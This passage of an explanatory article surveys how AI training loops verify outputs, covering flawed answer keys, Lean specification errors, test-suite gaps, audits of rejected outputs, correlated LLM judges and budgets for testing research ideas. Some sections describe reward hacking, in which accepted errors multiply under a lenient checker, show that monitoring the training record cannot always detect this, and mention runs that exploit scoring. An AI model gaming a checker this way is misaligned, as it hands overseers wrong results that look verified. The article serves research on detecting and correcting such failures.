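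Chandra and colleagues avoided this by having the models substitute specific values and report a number, which is the same for all equivalent expressions. Even then, two of their questions left a convention unspecified, so the answer key had to allow for more than one. Ansari and colleagues give an example where two common conventions for describing a magnetic material lead to energies that differ by a factor of four.

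Ansari and colleagues warn that training on flawed answer keys can reinforce wrong behaviour and penalise correct reasoning. In a self-training loop, a faulty key acts as a biased verifier, pulling the model towards the key writer's mistakes. Reviewing rejected answers, as both groups did, can reveal false rejections but not mistakes that the model and the key share, because those answers pass.

### Specifications that miss the point

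A proof checker can also enforce the wrong specification, because it checks the formal statement, not what its author meant. In Lean, for example, 3 - 5 equals 0 when both numbers are typed as natural numbers, so a careless translation can change the meaning of a formula that relies on ordinary subtraction.

A small error in a formal statement could also replace an open problem with one already solved. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that ordinary four-dimensional space has exotic versions, while the question about the sphere stayed open until 2026. If the statement named the space instead of the sphere, a valid proof would establish nothing new. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) separately considers whether the Lean statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden assumptions and whether the proof compiles. Comparing the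 statement with the conjecture still takes human judgement, but it is far less work than checking a long proof. A release of hundreds of results still requires a lot of reading. Leech and colleagues report that four days after OpenAI's October release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Test suites also cover only some inputs. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests, so a loop that trains on passing programs can reinforce errors that the tests don't reach. More tests reduce this risk, but they can also reject correct programs. If a developer writes tests by recording everything an existing program does, including the exact wording of its error messages, a correct program that words them differently will fail, and the suite becomes a typicality filter. Such checks are hard to get right.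 Ansari and colleagues note that even after experts had curated SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, later audits found more defects in its checks.

### True but unimportant

Lean checks a proof the same way whether the theorem is trivial or famous. In early 2026, people and AI systems solved about 50 of the roughly 1,000 problems on a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that several of the solutions were at the level of challenging homework exercises. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture about another Erdős problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had studied that question for nearly 80 years, according to OpenAI (2026).

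Anyone who wants to rank such results still has to rely on judges or measures of attention. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare problems in pairs, and describes the ranking as "not an expert consensus". djbinder's ranking by mentions measures how much people have already written about a problem. This is a sensible way to find out whether AI can solve problems mathematicians care about, but it ranks important questions low if few people have asked them.

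Correct results may also have little immediate use. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release. One is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, but its theoretical speed-up is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. He expects the value to come from people understanding the new ideas and using them elsewhere. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, similarly quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." A proof checker can't measure understanding, so a loop that rewards only accepted proofs gives no extra reward for an illuminating one.

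### Research before the calculation

Physics has far fewer exact checks than mathematics. Chandra and colleagues describe the main aim of physics as constructing theories of the physical world. Physicists then have to ask the right questions about a theory and turn them into concrete calculations. Only these calculations produce answers that a program can compare with a key.

Agents have done much better at this last stage than at the earlier ones. Astra solved nearly all of the calculations, but Chandra and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Ansari and colleagues gave several open physics problems to agents of a kind that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures, but the agents didn't fully solve any of the physics problems.

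The lack of a checker is a plausible reason, but probably not the only one. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents asked to invent new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They also found that when a problem proves too hard, current agents are poor at finding an easier one that is still worth solving, as a good researcher would. They acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

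## Separating new truths from new errors when no exact check exists

In physics and most other fields, no program can confirm that a new claim is true. A developer can still use distance from familiar outputs to decide which claims to check closely, instead of discarding the unusual ones unchecked.

### A second check and the base rate

In the example of 1,000 solutions, 100 were far from the reference, and 10 of those were correct. Suppose a developer keeps the 900 typical solutions and sends the other 100 to a slower check, such as expert review or an attempt to reach the result by another route. If this check accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it passes on average 9 of the 10 novel-correct solutions and 4.5 of the 90 wrong ones, so 67% of those accepted are right. Adding them to the 900 gives an overall accuracy of 79.8%, compared with 80% for the typicality filter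 alone.

If only 1 of the 100 is correct, the same check passes an average of 0.9 correct solutions and 4.95 wrong ones, so about 15% of the accepted solutions are correct. The check accepts more correct solutions than wrong ones only when over about 5% of the candidates are correct. For 90% of the accepted solutions to be correct, a third of the candidates must be correct.

When correct candidates are this rare, false acceptances matter much more than false rejections. Passing every correct solution would raise the share of accepted solutions that are correct from 15% to only 17%, while letting through only 0.5% of the wrong ones would raise it to 65%. An earlier measurement that takes little compute can also help by raising the share of correct candidates before the check. For mislabelled photographs, the time a network took to learn each example served this purpose.

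A second check can be worthwhile even after a seemingly exact one. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models compare 226,000 answers to maths problems that a rule-based program had marked wrong with the reference answers. The two models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found only one mistake. Most of these false rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation, so they show that the program compared answers poorly but are little evidence that it rejected new ideas.

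A small language model can recheck only the answers that a checking program rejects, to recover any that are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that this improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. But it notes that nobody reported how often the small model accepts a wrong answer, which is the rate that matters most when few rejected answers are correct.

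### Auditing the rejects

A developer can estimate how many correct outputs a filter rejects by thoroughly checking a random sample of its rejects. If 2 of 50 outputs sampled from 1,000 rejects are correct, the best estimate is that 40 of the 1,000 were correct, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 137. Even if none of the 50 were correct, the filter could still have rejected about 70 correct outputs. A small audit therefore can't show that a filter is good, though it can reveal a very bad one.

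The rate of false rejection is just as uncertain. If the filter kept 200 correct outputs, losing 5 means it rejected 2% of the correct ones, and losing 137 means it rejected 41%. Lawyers have the same problem when they search large collections for relevant documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors grossly exaggerate how precisely samples can measure *recall*, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. A sample of 2,400 documents can estimate a simple percentage to within about 2 percentage points. But if 1% of the documents are relevant, the sample contains only about 24 of them, and an estimated recall of 75% has a margin of error of about 17 points.

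Developers can get more from an audit by sampling where false rejections are likely. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested verification programs written by language models and found that 88–96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case for a task, right or wrong, so a task on which everything fails is a good place to start. Because false rejections cluster in this way, a developer learns less from 50 rejects drawn from five tasks than from 50 drawn from fifty, and the range of 5 to 137 would be too narrow for the five-task sample.

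Accepted outputs need auditing as well. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) audited both accepted and rejected outputs on a small scale, for verifiers that a language model had written to check counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of the researchers judged 177 outputs and found that 99 of the 101 accepted were valid and 74 of the 76 rejected were invalid. These results are good, but two errors in 76 rejections are compatible with a true error rate from about 0.3% to 9%.

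Auditors also make mistakes. If 40 of 1,000 rejects are correct and the auditor mistakes 2% of the other 960 for correct ones, a full audit will count about 59 correct rejects instead of 40. The audit's rules can also change the result substantially. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had passed an original test suite but failed an extended one. Under the first version of the rules, 69% of these programs were classified as wrong. That figure fell to 60% and then to 48% as the researchers refined the rules for recognising other causes of failure, such as faulty extra tests and mismatched conventions.

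### Weighting the outputs an audit recovers

A developer who audits some groups more heavily than others can correct for the imbalance if the sampling rates are known. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 rejects come from tasks on which every output failed, and the developer audits 20% of these and 2% of the other 800. In training, each correct output recovered from the first group gets a weight of 1/0.20 = 5, and each one from the second gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. Averaged over possible audits, the weighted outputs have the same effect on an update as including every correct reject, provided that each correct reject had some chance of being audited.

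A single audit can be far from that average, because one output with a weight of 50 may dominate an update. Weighting also can't restore variety. If only one reject uses a method and the audit samples 5% of rejects, the method has a 95% chance of being lost.

Gupta and Joshi describe a technique that needs less computation. It sends about 10% of a program's rejections to a small verifier, estimates the rate of false rejection and adjusts every training update for it. When researchers created false rejections that depended on an answer's format, the technique raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed when the reference answers contained the model's habitual mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates, which measure how many rejections are mistaken but don't identify which ones.

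### When accepted errors grow

Errors that a checker accepts can multiply during training. *Reward hacking* is the general term for training that raises a score while making the model worse at the task the score is meant to measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) analyses how this happens in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, assuming a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

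Let *G* be the correct answers, *H* the accepted errors and *N* the rejected answers. For each group, let *s* be the change in the model's weights that most increases the log of the group's probability. If *q* is the share of accepted answers that are errors, this share grows exactly when

(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q* × ‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and is larger when errors make up more of the accepted answers. In the simplest case, the model has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable score. The share of errors then grows whenever the accepted error is more likely than the correct answer, for example if their probabilities are 30% and 20%. Ordinary gradient steps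 widen this 3 to 2 ratio, whereas the ideal update described earlier would keep it the same.

Moya and colleagues proved that monitoring the record of accepted and rejected answers during training can't guarantee that this problem is found and reversed. Suppose the checker accepts answers A and B, but only one is correct. The checker gives the same rewards whichever one it is, so the training records are identical, including every probability and weight update. Any rule that uses only this record must therefore make the same correction in both cases. If the rule makes B less likely, it suppresses an error if B is wrong, but a correct answer if B is right. This limitation applies to a rule that suppresses whichever answer is less typical.

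The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible case, but a monitor may still work on a particular task. Someone who knows enough about the task may be able to rule out one of the two cases, and an audit that labels B as wrong does so directly. Moya and colleagues use such labels in a method called *projected audit correction*:

1. Audit some of the accepted answers and find the errors among them.
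2. Calculate the weight change that would make those errors less likely.
3. Remove the part of this change that would alter the checker's overall acceptance rate.
4. Add the rest to the ordinary training update.

The third step protects correct answers. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so if the correction doesn't change the total acceptance rate, any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. For example, if 30% of all answers are correct and 30% are accepted errors, a correction that cuts accepted errors by 5 percentage points leaves 35% correct and 25% accepted errors. Without this step, the correction could suppress both groups, because the same weights produce both.

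The correction reduces errors only if it is stronger than the pressure from ordinary training. The theorem also assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model produces. A partial audit can still work if correcting the audited errors would change the weights in roughly the same way as correcting the rest.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, that had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker examined only part of each answer. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. This is a good result for so few labels, but the task was artificial and the prompts steered the model towards one kind of error, so a few audits revealed a lot about the rest.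 Errors in new research are likely to be more varied.

Assuming that the checker never rejects a correct answer also rules out the loss that typicality filters cause. Moya and colleagues show that when a checker does reject correct answers, the model's overall accuracy can fall even as accepted errors become rarer. Suppose accepted correct answers rise from 30% to 35% of all answers, while rejected correct answers fall from 10% to 3%. Overall accuracy then falls from 40% to 38%, and only an audit of the rejected answers would reveal the drop.

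### Scoring examples by their effect on training

A developer with trusted data can also estimate whether training on a new example would help the model with that data. FROST, which Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026) describe in *Let Training Guide Selection*, does this while a model trains on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. For each synthetic example *i*, it calculates

*uᵢ* = *R* · *gᵢ*

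where *gᵢ* is the gradient of the model's loss on the example and *R* is a running average of the gradients on real data. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive *u* means that a small step on the synthetic example should also reduce the loss on real data. FROST estimates this effect from a small part of the model, usually its last layer, without taking the step and measuring the result.

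The filter first averages the scores in each batch. If the average is close to or moderately above that of recent batches, FROST keeps the whole batch. Otherwise, in the public tests, it dropped roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of the batch and anything with an unusually high score. Very high scores were a poor guide to lasting improvement. In a short image-recognition experiment, the highest-scoring batches led to a higher early peak in accuracy, but after 30 steps accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for batches with moderate scores.

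Training on the synthetic data FROST kept worked better than training on all of it in each main test. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, FROST dropped about a quarter of the synthetic images and raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points, depending on the image generator. When a model learned to translate questions into database queries, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 65.7%. In an advertising system at Meta, adding all the synthetic data made predictions 0.21% worse than training on real data alone, while adding only the data FROST kept made them 0.10% better.

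This score is more informative than an example's likelihood, since two equally surprising examples can have opposite effects on real-data loss. An unusual example can score well if what the model learns from it also helps on the real data. But FROST still favours what the real data covers. If no problem in the real data needs a certain new method, training on that method may not affect real-data loss, in which case *u* is zero for both correct and wrong examples of it. Rare cases in the real data have a similar problem, because common cases dominate the average *R*. The tests used ordinary real data of the same kind, so they don't show how FROST treats novel-correct examples.

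### Evidence from outside the model

A model's own confidence is also of limited help. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, had models answer a question, told them that most of their peers disagreed and let them answer again. An ideal filter would block changes from right to wrong and allow changes from wrong to right. But a filter can identify a harmful change only by recognising that the first answer was correct, so its performance is limited by how well the model can distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

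Hu measured this knowledge with signals such as stated confidence, token probabilities and internal activations. Across six families of models, the best signal ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 64–89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A classifier that read the models' written reasons for changing their answers did no better than chance. Hu concludes that giving a model new information before it revises an answer helps more than filtering afterwards. For example, models abandoned correct answers about 2.2 times as often when they saw a panel agree on a wrong answer as when they saw a mixed panel.

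Experiments can supply such information. They are most useful when the new claim and the accepted view predict different results, because a result that both predict can't favour either. Suppose 1% of a system's novel claims are true, true claims pass an experimental test 90% of the time and false ones pass 5% of the time. After one successful test, the chance that a claim is true is 15%, as with the second check. A successful replication raises it to 77%, and another raises it to 98%.

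These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. If a faulty instrument caused the first success, repeating the measurement with the same instrument adds almost no evidence. Replication by another group with a different method is stronger evidence because it is less likely to share the fault.

Some results take months or years. Yang and Shi avoided the wait in their study of surprising claims by using tables of finished experiments, but a system working on open questions can't. It can store an untested claim with its prediction and leave it out of the training set until the result is known. This keeps the system from training on the claim if it is wrong and lets it use the claim later if it is right.

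### What a panel of judges is worth

Developers often use several language-model judges as a substitute for replication. The benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *c* between their errors, a standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

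The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found similar dependence when judges chose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more accurate individually, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't ensure independence.

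The next table shows how such correlations affect the filtering of 1,000 novel candidates, of which 10 are correct. Each of two judges accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones, and the developer keeps a candidate only if both accept it. The calculation assumes the correlation is the same for correct and wrong candidates.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Correct candidates kept | Wrong candidates kept | Share of kept candidates that are correct |
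|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| 0.21 | 8.3 | 12.4 | 40% |
| 0.56 | 8.6 | 28.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% |

With a correlation of 0.56, the second judge raises the share from 15% to 23%, when an independent one would raise it to 77%.

Mixing weaker and stronger judges can make a panel more independent. Hossain and colleagues combined six strong models with five small ones and got the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges. But the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three strong models alone, because the added judges were less accurate.

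Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the mistakes judges share and to choose a voting rule. If the judges will evaluate novel outputs, the examples should include unusual correct answers, because judges that disagree often enough on ordinary material to look independent may still all reject the same unfamiliar proof.

### Dividing a limited testing budget

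A research system can run full checks on only some of its ideas, so it needs a way to choose them. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups its ideas by research direction, ranks the groups and the ideas in them, and assigns some ideas to agents that write and run code. It assigns some of the highest-ranked ideas and some that are uncertain or little explored. The system had at most 300 runs for each of five programming tasks.

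In one round of a separate task, choosing training data for a language model, the system tested two ideas from the top group. The highest-ranked idea scored 0.119, while the one ranked fifth of six scored 0.377 and tied for the best result so far. One case can't show how often low-ranked ideas succeed, but the system would have missed this one if it had tested only the highest-ranked ideas.

AIM also audits each finished solution. If an agent implemented something other than its assigned idea, the auditor rewrites the idea's description to match the code, so that the right idea gets the credit. The auditor also discards results that are trivial, don't fit the task or exploit the scoring, though these runs still count against the budget.

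Choi and colleagues tested the value of each part on one task, speeding up a standard calculation in language models. The full system scored 90.5%. The score fell to 88.1% when they replaced the flexible division of the budget with a fixed schedule, to 87.6% when they removed the auditor, and to 85.9% when they removed the grouping and ranking. The auditor is itself a language model, so it could also misjudge an unusual solution, and the scores don't measure how many valid results it discarded.

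Choi and colleagues also calculated when a system should spread its tests widely. If there are *K* directions, *G* of them are good and nothing indicates which, testing *C* different directions finds at least one good one with probability

1 − (*K* − *G* choose *C*) / (*K* choose *C*)

If 5 of 100 directions are good, testing ten at random finds at least one good direction about 42% of the time, and raising that chance to 90% takes 37 tests. If 50 are good, ten tests almost always find one, and the budget is better spent on improving the implementation.

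Random choice can be hard to beat even when a ranking exists. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) had a small language model write 16 research ideas on each of ten topics and compared ways of choosing which to develop further. Developing four random ideas per topic produced an average of 22.2 strong, distinct proposals in total, slightly more than the 21.8 from developing every idea in a larger selection, and cost 9% less. Choosing four that were both highly ranked and unlike one another produced 23.7. The same model wrote and scored the ideas, and nobody carried them out, so these figures reflect the model's opinion of its own proposals.

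Targeted checks can prevent damage during training much better than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained on their own answers, with correct labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented a collapse in performance when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Random checks are still needed to estimate what targeted checks miss.

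A developer can split full checks between the candidates that a judge rates highest and a random sample of the rest. With 1,000 unusual candidates and 100 checks, for example, the developer might check the top 60 and a random 40 of the other 940. Each correct candidate in the random sample then represents 940/40 = 23.5 correct candidates among the 940. If 47 of those 940 candidates are correct, the sample will contain two of them on average, but it has about a one in eight chance of containing none.
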